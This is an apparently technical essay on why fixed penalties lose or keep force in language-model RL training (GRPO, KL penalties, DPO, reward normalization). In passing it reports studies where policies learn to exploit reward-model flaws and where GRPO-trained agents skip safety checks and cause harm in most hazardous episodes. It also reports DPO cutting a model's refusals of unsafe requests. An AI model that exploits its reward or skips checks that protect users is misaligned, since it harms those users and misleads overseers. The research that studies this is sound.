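The expected update also doesn't show how unevenly a rare penalty is applied. If none of the 16 rollouts in a GRPO group violates the rule, the penalty doesn't change their rewards, so the group provides no information about it. The chance of this is (1 − p)^16, where p is the violation rate, which gives 44% at a rate of 5%, 85% at 1% and 98% at 0.1%. If each training step has 512 rollouts in 32 groups, about 18 groups contain a violation at a rate of 5%, and about five do at 1%. At 0.1%, about 60% of steps contain no violation.

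The groups that do contain one keep their strength. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group with two possible rewards. Without division by the spread of rewards, and with one number controlling the behavior, a group of G rollouts with k violations lowers the log-odds by

ηc × k(G − k) / G²

A group of 16 with one violation produces an update of 0.059ηc, whatever the violation rate p. The average update over groups with at least one violation is 0.080ηc when p is 5% and 0.059ηc when p is 0.1%. The average over all groups becomes 47 times smaller between those two rates. The penalty loses most of its marginal effect because it is applied less often, though each application still has about the same effect.

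Groups without a violation can still affect the model through other rewards. In the counseling example, the reward model's apparent preference for "Okay" applies only to replies that contain the word, so a group without one can't reinforce the habit either. If the penalty outweighs the preference at one rate of the habit, it should do so at every rate, at least in the simple model.

*TAP* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent can check before it takes a risky action. Acting without checking usually succeeds and earns slightly more. Groups without an accident therefore train the agent to check less, however large the accident penalty is.

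Penalties can still work well while violations are common. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks through shell commands and penalized destructive actions. Over five runs, it averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when the reward depended only on the task's outcome. They stress that a penalty provides a signal only when some rollouts in a group violate the rule and others don't. It would therefore also fail if *every* rollout broke the rule, and their recipe adds a few demonstrations of compliant behavior early in training.

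### How often rewards are identical

Researchers have mostly measured this problem in mathematics, where each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A group provides no signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G answers is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives a chance of 43% when the model succeeds 90% of the time and 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time.

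Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, using the share of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B got right on each. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would provide no signal. The figure is still 17% for groups of 64, partly because the model solved 11% of the problems in all or none of its attempts. They then simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts with the same mix of difficulties. The share of groups without a signal rose toward 100% as the simulated policy mastered the prompts.

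Actual training runs give similar figures. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each trained for 500 steps. On average, all the answers in a group received the same reward in 28% to 45% of groups. In one model with a rate of 40%, the answers were all wrong in 25% of groups and all correct in 15%. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 35% of prompts gave no signal in its runs.

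He and colleagues also compared 245 training setups and found that the share of such groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the setups differed in model size and problem difficulty, which also affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation makes the share a useful warning sign without showing how much harm it does. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found that the share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in runs that later collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends logging the share from the first step because other measurements can look normal after learning has stopped.

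Safety training seems especially prone to this, because models already trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse every time. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how eight refusals of one request can all earn the full reward and so produce no reward-driven update. In that study, GRPO showed no learning on an initial set of 30 prompts, which the researchers then enlarged to 1,000. Identical rewards are a plausible explanation, but this is unconfirmed because the researchers didn't report how many groups had them.

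### Attempts to recover the signal

The most direct remedy is to discard these groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full, as DAPO does. He and colleagues tested DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. It reached 68.3% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 65.0% for GRPO, but generated 1.8 times as many rollouts.

DAPO would need many more rollouts for a rare penalty. If the penalty were the only thing that made rewards differ, DAPO would fill every batch with groups that contain a violation. Each update would then push with nearly constant strength, and the violation rate p would fall exponentially with the number of updates. But at a rate of 0.1%, only about one group of 16 in 63 contains a violation. As p falls, the number of rollouts needed for each update grows as fast as the updates would otherwise have shrunk, so p still declines as 1/t when t is measured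 in rollouts.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, tried to avoid this waste by choosing prompts more carefully. Their method, Pilot-Commit, first samples a fraction of the rollouts for each prompt as a pilot, then generates the rest only for prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75%. To reach the same accuracy, GRPO needed up to 1.9 times as many rollouts and DAPO up to 4.0 times as many, although GRPO did about as well in two of the four comparisons with small groups. Pilot-Commit also drops a prompt from later rounds if every pilot answer is correct. This makes sense for mathematics problems but could be risky for penalties, because if the behavior returned on a dropped prompt, there would be no rollout to penalize.

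Other methods keep the groups but change how the advantage is calculated. Zhang and colleagues replace the group's success rate with an estimate that never reaches 0 or 1. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the estimate is 9/10, so each answer keeps a small positive advantage. Combined with allocating rollouts adaptively, this cut training computation by about 48% without reducing accuracy. A method from He and colleagues adds invented rewards to the group when calculating its mean and spread. This reduced the share of groups without a signal to between 11% and 18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points.

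These adjustments would add little to the effect of a rare penalty. If all 16 rollouts are clean, the estimate used by Zhang and colleagues would put the rate of violations at 1/18 and give each rollout an advantage of c/18. But making clean replies more likely has little effect when they already make up 99% of the total. In the simple model, a group with no violations lowers the log-odds of a violation by about 0.0006ηc, roughly a hundredth of the effect of a group with one violation.

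*Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of remedies on about 4,300 mathematics problems, all of which the original model had solved eight times out of eight. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Adding invented zeros to the rewards helped the smaller model but worked less well than ordinary GRPO on the larger one.

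Asking the model itself to write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight worked best, raising the averages to 31.5 and 41.2. The equivalent for a penalty on "Okay" replies would be to ask the model for a few, so that there is something to penalize.

Another way to produce mistakes is to sample less predictably. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Too Correct to Learn*, generated half of each group by choosing evenly among the model's most likely next tokens. Their 4-billion-parameter model then solved 41.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 26.6% after ordinary GRPO. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own selection of problems, it helped the smaller model but gave the larger one a lower average than ordinary GRPO did. Random variation apparently helps only when it produces mistakes that are useful for training.

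### Baselines from a learned value function

PPO's baseline comes from a network called a critic or value function. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) presents the critic and GRPO's group mean as two estimates of the same quantity. As with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a reward that the critic predicts perfectly leads to no further learning.

If a behavior with probability p carries a penalty of c, an accurate critic predicts −cp. A penalized rollout then has an advantage of −c(1 − p), as before. A clean rollout has an advantage of +cp even if every other rollout on the prompt is clean, so groups without a violation now contribute to the update. But each clean rollout contributes only 0.0001ηc when p is 1%, and the expected update is still −ηcp(1 − p).

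An outdated critic can add noise to the updates, but it doesn't weaken the penalty's average effect. Suppose the true rate of violations is 1% but the critic still predicts an old rate of 30%. A penalized rollout then has an advantage of −0.7c instead of −0.99c, which looks like a weaker penalty. But clean rollouts have +0.3c instead of +0.01c, and on average the two errors cancel. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* gives the general condition: a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the answer it is used to judge.

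The group mean is noisy too. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that for a problem with a 50% success rate, doubling the group from 8 to 16 reduces the baseline's typical error only from 0.19 to 0.13. A critic can learn from many prompts and doesn't need a group. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a critic with a single response per prompt does as well as or better than a group baseline. According to *Le Critique*, though, critics help less when they are poorly trained.

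A critic can also update its prediction during the reply. *S3AC* (2026) shows a critic whose predicted reward rises as the model makes progress on a solution, which gives different tokens different advantages. With an "Okay" penalty, the prediction should drop as soon as the word appears, so that word would receive most of the penalty. GRPO normally gives every token in the reply the same advantage. A critic could therefore make each penalty more precise, but a rare behavior would still rarely be penalized.

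### What the probe test would show

Suppose the early copy of a model opens 30% of its replies with "Okay" and the late copy opens only 0.1% that way. If the comparison doesn't match these rates, the expected shift in log-odds would be 0.21ηc for the early copy and 0.001ηc for the late one, so the late copy would seem about 200 times less responsive.

If the experimenter first brings the behavior's rate in the late copy back to 30%, the formula gives 0.21ηc for both copies, so the penalty acts at full strength again. The expected update depends on the learning rate, the size of the penalty and the current rate of the behavior, but not on the number of earlier penalties.

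The results of an unmatched test could also resemble other hallmarks of habituation. If the experimenter switched off the penalty for a while, the reward model's preference might bring "Okay" back to 30% on its own. Restoring the penalty would then have a large effect, which would look like spontaneous recovery. And when the "Okay" penalty had little effect, a new penalty on another common habit would still work well, which would look like stimulus specificity.

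The effect declines with repetition and returns after a rest, as in habituation. But the definition of habituation also assumes that each pulse delivers the same stimulus. Here the stimulus changes, because an update in the late copy contains about 1/300 as many penalized replies as one in the early copy.

When the rates are hard to match, the experimenter can instead divide the shift in log-odds by the number of penalized replies that produced it. Under the formula, this figure is proportional to 1 − p, so each penalized reply should move the late copy about 1.4 times as far as the early one. If each reply moved the late copy less than the early one, the rarity of the behavior could not explain the difference.

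## Where a fixed reward settles under a KL penalty or preference tuning

Without a KL penalty, a fixed penalty on "Okay" replies keeps making them rarer, though ever more slowly. With a KL penalty, the decline stops at a definite frequency, where the increase in the KL penalty from moving further from the reference model equals the gain from avoiding the penalty on "Okay". DPO slows down because it gives each pair of answers less weight as the model learns to favor the preferred one.

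### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and suppose that training can give each reply y any probability π(y). It then maximizes

sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where r(y) is the reward and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every reply:

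r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives a full derivation and shows that there is only one maximum. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls this optimum the "reward-tilted reference".

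Before renormalization, a penalty of c multiplies the probability of each offending reply by exp(−c/β) and leaves the other replies unchanged. The odds of the behavior therefore change by the same factor, and its log-odds shift by −c/β. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model opens 60% of its replies with "Okay", which is odds of 1.5. A penalty of 0.5 on that opening multiplies the odds by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which lowers the odds to about 0.01 and the rate to about 1%.

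The number of updates doesn't appear in the formula, so once the policy has reached the optimum, further training neither wears the shift away nor adds to it. With one number controlling the behavior, as in the earlier calculations, the expected change in log-odds per update is

−ηp(1 − p) × (c + βs)

where s is the shift in log-odds from the reference model so far. At the start s is zero and only the penalty acts. When s reaches −2.5, the KL term cancels half of the penalty's push, and at −5 it cancels all of it. The penalty's own contribution is still −ηcp(1 − p), exactly what it would be at that rate without a KL term.

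A probe test at this point would be misleading without the twin. A copy trained with the penalty would not change, so it would look completely unresponsive. Its twin, trained without the penalty, would start drifting back toward 60% at the rate the formula predicts for a behavior that rare.

Real training runs may stop well before the optimum. If ηc is 0.1 and the rate is already close to 1%, the remaining log-odds distance to the optimum shrinks by only about two-thirds every 5,000 updates.

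### When another reward favors the behavior

Now suppose that the reward model also gives 0.3 for an "Okay" opening. The net reward is −0.2, the log-odds shift by −2, and the habit settles at about 17%. Without the penalty, the reward model's 0.3 would raise the rate to 97%. The penalty still lowers the log-odds by 5, the same as when it acts alone, and it lowers the rate by 80 percentage points instead of 59. The fact that 17% of replies still open with "Okay" after thousands of penalties therefore does not show that the model has become used to them.

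An experimenter could distinguish this balance from habituation by changing the size of the penalty. Each extra 0.1 of penalty should lower the log-odds by 1, so a penalty of 0.8 should bring the rate back down to 1%. The rate should also settle at the same level however long the penalty has been applied.

This explanation only works if β is large enough. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried values between 0.03 and 0.1 for ordinary GRPO on a summarization task. NVIDIA used 0.0001 in the long training run that *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes. With β that small, a penalty of 0.5 would shift the log-odds by 5,000 at the optimum, so a leftover habit would need another explanation. Many developers now omit the KL term. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among recent models trained without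 it. His own team left it out after finding that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Without a KL term, a habit with a constant net reward of −0.2 has no equilibrium at 17%.

β can also change during training. The first researchers to train language models on human feedback chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy had drifted too far. At that pace β can double in 35 updates. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.2, a fixed penalty of 0.5 would shift the log-odds by only −2.5, and the habit would climb from 1% to 11%. That would be a real decline in the penalty's standing effect. It would depend on how far all the rewards together had moved the policy, though, and not on how often this penalty had been applied. Lambert notes that developers who still use a KL penalty now mostly keep β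 small and fixed.

### Moving the reference model

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The KL penalty is then measured from that copy, so earlier changes are no longer penalized. Ackermann and colleagues show that if every round of training reaches its optimum, the shifts add up, and k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/k in place of β.

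The table continues the example with β = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5. The columns differ in how much the reward model adds to the score of a response that opens with "Okay".

| Rounds completed | Pays nothing | Pays 0.3 | Pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 17% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.007% | 2.7% | 92% |
| 3 | under 0.0001% | 0.4% | 97% |

Resetting the reference model during training therefore keeps the habit from settling at an intermediate rate. Each reset pushes the habit further in the direction favored by the stronger incentive, so it becomes more common if the penalty is slightly too small.

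Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. The reward rose quickly after each reset and then leveled off. They also compared two runs, one with β at 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and the other with β at 0.06 and no resets. After five resets, the reward model scored the two runs about the same, as the formula predicts. But a stronger model, used in place of human judges, scored the summaries from the run with resets much higher. The formula can't explain this difference because it describes only where training ends. The researchers think that the path training takes also matters, and that long rounds with a strong KL penalty keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

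The reset causes the recovery, although the reward curve alone could suggest habituation followed by recovery. *Scaling Up RL* reports something similar from NVIDIA's run. The KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank, so the engineers reset the reference model whenever progress stalled or scores fell. After the first reset they resumed with the same setup, and scores on held-out problems kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. Because the KL coefficient β was only 0.0001, clearing that memory may have mattered as much as changing the reference model.

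*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference model at regular intervals so that a constant incentive acts gradually. The training reduces the reward for long reasoning, and a model that adapts too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The refreshes limit how far the policy can move at once, but not how far it can move in total.

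Unwanted changes can also accumulate over repeated rounds of training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each with newly collected preferences and a new reward model. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy kept moving further from the original model. Once it had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, it could not recover, and its average score from the simulated human judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting every round from the original model was the most reliable choice, although it limits how much the policy can build on earlier rounds. Because the reward models changed, this experiment doesn't show what happens when one fixed reward is repeated.

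A reset can also move the policy back toward the original model. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) periodically reset the policy to an average of its earlier versions, then restarted that average from the original model. On a translation task, this undid most of the drift in the model's English, and performance on the rewarded task recovered within 5,000 steps.

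### The shrinking weight in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same optimum and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the difference between their rewards is

m = β × [ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))]

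This is the reward margin that the policy has already learned. It corresponds to a probability of σ(m) that a person would prefer y_w, where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). DPO trains the policy to make that probability high, and each update follows

change in weights ∝ β × σ(−m) × [∇ ln π(y_w) − ∇ ln π(y_l)]

The bracket makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the weight σ(−m) determines how strongly. At the start, the policy is identical to the reference model, so m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. As training widens the margin, the weight falls to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. Rafailov and colleagues included the weight because the model could degenerate when they left it out.

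The weight equals 1 − σ(m), the gap between the recorded preference and the policy's prediction of it. It works much like the error term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the weight on pairs the models had not trained on. Over the first 4,500 training examples from one dataset, the average weight fell by 44% and 47% in two small models, but by 16% and 4% in two models with about 7 billion parameters. On a second dataset, the declines ranged from 5% to 68%.

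The decline in the weight resembles habituation in two ways. It begins with the first repetitions, and it is fairly specific to the stimulus, since a pair that shows an unfamiliar fault still has a margin near zero and a weight near 0.5. But the weight fails the required test of spontaneous recovery, because a stored model keeps its margins and the weight therefore stays the same during a pause. If training on other data erodes a margin, the weight rises, but only because the model has lost part of what it had learned. The weight doesn't show dishabituation either, since an unrelated pair changes it only if that pair happens to change the margin.

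Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.5. This is another elicited recovery, but it may not help much. In summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, DPO with resets scored within two percentage points of ordinary DPO for all four models.

DPO gives updates less weight as the margin m grows, which slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. If 12% of the people comparing two answers choose the one the others reject, the opposing updates cancel at m = 2, and the margin settles there. If everyone agrees, as they would under a consistent rule against "Okay", the updates don't cancel at any finite margin, and m keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of updates. The policy can also move a long way before the weight becomes small. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities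 has changed by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. A variant called IPO instead trains toward a fixed margin, so updates reverse if the policy overshoots it.

### When preferred answers become less likely too

Unlike penalized rollouts, DPO's rejected answers come from a fixed dataset, so training can keep lowering their probability long after the policy has stopped producing anything like them. The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, which can widen while both answers become less likely. Researchers call the drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement."

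In one of Mouiche and Bahi's small models, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 on average and that of rejected answers by 26.4. This widened the gap between them by 14.5, as intended, but made a typical preferred answer about 150,000 times less likely. In one of the larger models, the log-probability of preferred answers hardly changed.

A single update shows how this can happen. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For a small step, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

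g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If the model represents the two answers similarly, the second term can outweigh the first, so the preferred answer loses probability.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, demonstrated this with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.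 By the same reasoning, pairs of replies that differ only in an opening "Okay" could be a risky way to teach a model to avoid the word.

A related explanation is that when training makes one word less likely, the lost probability goes mostly to the word that was already most likely. Suppose a model gives four possible next words probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. The update raises the other words' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so a modest step changes the figures to 71.2%, 19.3%, 8.6% and 0.9%. The 20% word loses more percentage points than the word being suppressed. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and argues that it accumulates over many pairs until it outweighs the push toward the preferred answers.

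Part of the decline may be harmless. *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes an argument that applies when the preferred answers are typical of what the reference model writes. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over those answers is then the negative of a KL divergence, so the average is never above zero. Any move away from the reference model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers, even if the model's new answers are just as good.

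Researchers still disagree about the main cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one step on an isolated pair worked as intended, and suggests that displacement comes from interference between related pairs. Razin and colleagues' one-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without this interference, though interference could still make it worse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

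Mouiche and Bahi reduced the problem by weakening the push on a rejected answer once it was already very unlikely. In the small model described above, preferred answers then gained 1.2 in log-probability instead of losing 11.9. The training signal also stayed strong for longer, with the average weight falling by 25% instead of 44%, because the margins grew more slowly.

Removing the push against rejected answers altogether could be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this push worked against the desired result early in training but later influenced how the model handled prompts unlike those in the training data. The later effect may help explain why DPO generalizes better than training on good answers alone.

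## How reward normalization changes the strength of a fixed penalty

A reward function may subtract 1 for every violation throughout training. But most training methods rescale rewards before using them, usually by subtracting a mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. The standard deviation depends on the rollouts, so the effective penalty can change even if the developer keeps it fixed at 1. When the standard deviation is 0.5, a penalty of 1 counts as 2. If the standard deviation later grows to 5, the same penalty counts as 0.2. This change is called reward-scale drift, and it was missing from the formulas in the earlier sections because they left out the division.

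### Running estimates of the reward scale

One early reason to normalize came from video games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. A well-known game-playing agent, DQN, handled this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, which taught it to collect many rewards rather than large ones. To avoid clipping, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, introduced a method called PopArt. It keeps a running mean μ and deviation σ of the returns, which are the totals of present and future reward that the network learns to predict. Each new return Y updates them:

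μ ← (1 − b)μ + bY

ν ← (1 − b)ν + bY²

σ² = ν − μ²

The small number b controls how quickly old returns lose weight in the estimates. The network learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ, and whenever μ or σ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* applied this normalization only to value predictions. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended it to the policy update, where a fixed penalty changes the policy less when σ is larger.

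The standard deviation of returns often changes because the policy changes. If an agent's scores once ranged from 0 to 2 points and later range from 0 to 20, a fixed penalty becomes a tenth as large after normalization. A penalty can also raise the standard deviation it is divided by. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new penalty of 5 applies to a random 10% of episodes. The variance rises from 0.25 to 2.5, so the standard deviation rises to about 1.6. The normalized penalty is 10 at first but only about 3.2 once the running estimates adjust. Repetition causes this decline, and a pause in the penalties would reverse it. The normalized penalty would also rise, to 7.1, if the penalized behavior fell to 1% of episodes.

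Drift in σ changes the strength of all the rewards, including the penalty, relative to any term that σ doesn't divide, such as a KL penalty. It doesn't change how the penalty trades off against the other rewards, because σ divides them all alike. If σ doubles, "Okay" openings rise from 1% of replies to 11%, as they did when β doubled in the earlier example, although the model is as trainable as before.

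When normalization divides every term by σ, a change in overall scale may matter less. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), which proposes a later normalization method, found that the Adam optimizer already cancels much of any difference in scale, at least when losses are large. Normalization can also fail at extreme scales. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that on the simple game Catch, agents with PopArt scored 0.97 with ordinary rewards and 0.996 with rewards 1,000 times larger, but only 0.005 with rewards 1,000 times smaller. A lower limit on σ, which programmers often include to avoid dividing by a number near zero, could produce this pattern.

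A fixed penalty's relative strength can drift even without a divisor if a reward model supplies the scores. In the earlier case, "Okay" openings had a net reward of −0.2, with 0.3 from the reward model and a penalty of 0.5. If developers retrain the reward model and all its score gaps double, the net reward becomes +0.1, and the same penalty no longer discourages the habit. Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation wouldn't fix this, because the sign would stay the same, but rescaling the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty would.

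### Dividing by the group's spread

The original GRPO computes a separate divisor for every group of rollouts. As *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out, a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 then gets about the same advantages as one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

The strength of a fixed penalty therefore depends on how much everything else in the group varies. Suppose one of G rollouts incurs a penalty of c and would otherwise have earned the group's average. If the rewards before the penalty have a deviation of s, the penalized rollout's advantage is

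−c(1 − 1/G) / √(s² + c²(G − 1)/G²)

The table gives this advantage for groups of 32.

| Penalty | Without division | Other rewards spread widely (s = 5) | Other rewards spread narrowly (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97 | −0.19 | −1.8 |
| 4 | −3.9 | −0.77 | −4.5 |
| 8 | −7.8 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| 100 | −97 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

Rollouts for the same prompt tend to become more alike during training, so s, the standard deviation of their rewards, tends to shrink. Because rewards are divided by s, a penalty of 1 then gets stronger, which is the opposite of habituation. Increasing the penalty has less and less effect, however. *TAP* proves that if k of the G rollouts violate a rule and the penalty outweighs every other difference in reward, each violation has an advantage of −√((G − k)/k). For a single violation this is −√(G − 1), or about −5.6 in a group of 32, and a larger penalty can't make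 it more negative.

This ceiling is the same at the first update as at the ten-thousandth, so it is not habituation. The division also doesn't make up for a penalty being rare, since most groups still contain no violation to penalize.

Division can also magnify trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward depends on how many people named an item. If only one rollout in a group recommends an item that anyone named, that rollout gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another that also controlled the length of the recommendation lists did not.

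To limit such magnification, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) kept the divisor at or above 0.05 in one run in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*. In one of that run's training environments, 44% of groups had a deviation below 0.05. In those groups, a larger penalty can again have a larger effect, at least until it raises the deviation above 0.05.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends division because it adapts the size of the update to each prompt. But *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found, in a diagnostic run with graded rewards, that rewards rose faster and peaked higher without division. Developers who keep the division can still adjust a penalty's strength afterward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that the division cancels any multiplier already applied to right-or-wrong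 rewards, so it applies the multiplier to the advantages after dividing.

### When a larger penalty does not help

*TAP* tested larger penalties on agents that do routine office and data work with software tools. Every request in its benchmark, SafeTask, is harmless in itself, such as retiring some old database tables, but about 12% of episodes contain a hidden hazard, such as a nightly job that still depends on those tables. The agent can check for the hazard, which slightly reduces its reward. The researchers trained three models with GRPO for 40 steps, sampling 32 episodes per request, then repeated the training with all negative rewards multiplied by 4 or 8. The table shows how many of the hazardous episodes ended in harm.

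| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 4 | GRPO, penalty × 8 | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

GRPO made all three models more harmful, and they did more harm than before training even with the eightfold penalty. Larger penalties reduced harm in some cases, but the agents did not check more often in those cases. On a second benchmark, GRPO raised the harm rate from 31–51% to 86–99%.

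The task design is also a cause. The researchers made acting directly earn more on average because they think users care more about rare disasters than an average reflects. In an example from the paper, a 10% chance of losing 1.5 lowers the average reward by 0.15, while checking lowers it by 0.3, so any method that maximizes average reward should skip the check. A loss four times as large would lower the average by 0.6, which would make checking the better choice. Without the division in normalization, then, a larger penalty could have reversed the incentive.

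A simplified group shows how the division prevents this. Suppose one episode out of 32 includes a check, while the other 31 act directly and cause harm whenever the hazard is present. If no accident happens, the rewards differ only by the deduction for checking. The division magnifies that difference until the careful episode has an advantage of −5.6, the same as a catastrophe would get. If one accident happens and the penalty is enormous, the careful episode's advantage is only +0.18.

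When the hazard is present in 5% of episodes, about a fifth of these groups have no accident, and the careful episode's average advantage is about −0.9 however large the penalty is. When the hazard is present in 12%, the average is about +0.25, so even a huge penalty would favor checking only weakly. This fits the small improvement from the eightfold penalty.

Before training, the models avoided harm in only 8% to 21% of hazardous episodes, so they also had few careful episodes to learn from. Most configurations used a single random seed, so small differences in the table, such as the one between 99.0% and 99.3%, mean little. The larger penalties might also have had more effect in longer runs.

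### Risk aversion that fades

The last column of the table comes from a method that weights each rollout in proportion to exp(−ar), where r is the rollout's reward and a sets the degree of risk aversion, so the worst rollouts dominate the update. The researchers always set a to 2.

This aversion fades as the rewards in a group become more alike, if it is applied to raw rewards. The ratio between two rollouts' weights depends on a times the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are two standard deviations apart, the worse rollout gets 7.4 times as much weight when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1.2 times as much when it is 0.05. When the weights are almost equal, the method behaves like ordinary training on the average reward.

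*TAP* solves this by dividing the rewards by the group's deviation before computing the weights. Two rollouts that are two deviations apart then always have the same ratio of weights. Without this step, harm was higher in all three models, at 71.9%, 90.8% and 99.6%. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only the final models, so it doesn't show the aversion fading during training.

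The same division that caps a large penalty thus keeps risk aversion steady. The fading resembles habituation because a fixed setting gradually loses influence during training, but it depends on the spread of all the rewards, not on how often any one penalty has been applied. Pausing the penalty would restore the aversion only if the rewards spread out again.

### Several rewards with one divisor

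Developers often combine several rewards, for example for correctness, format and length. They usually add these up and then normalize the total. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images. In *BalCapRLa*, they prove that under this method a rollout's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total, so a point of reward for fluency counts the same as a point for accuracy.

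In some groups, normalizing the total reward removes the effect of one of the rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts that can each earn one point for each of two goals. If one rollout earns nothing and the other meets a single goal, the normalized advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout meets both goals, the advantages are the same, so the second goal adds nothing to the update.

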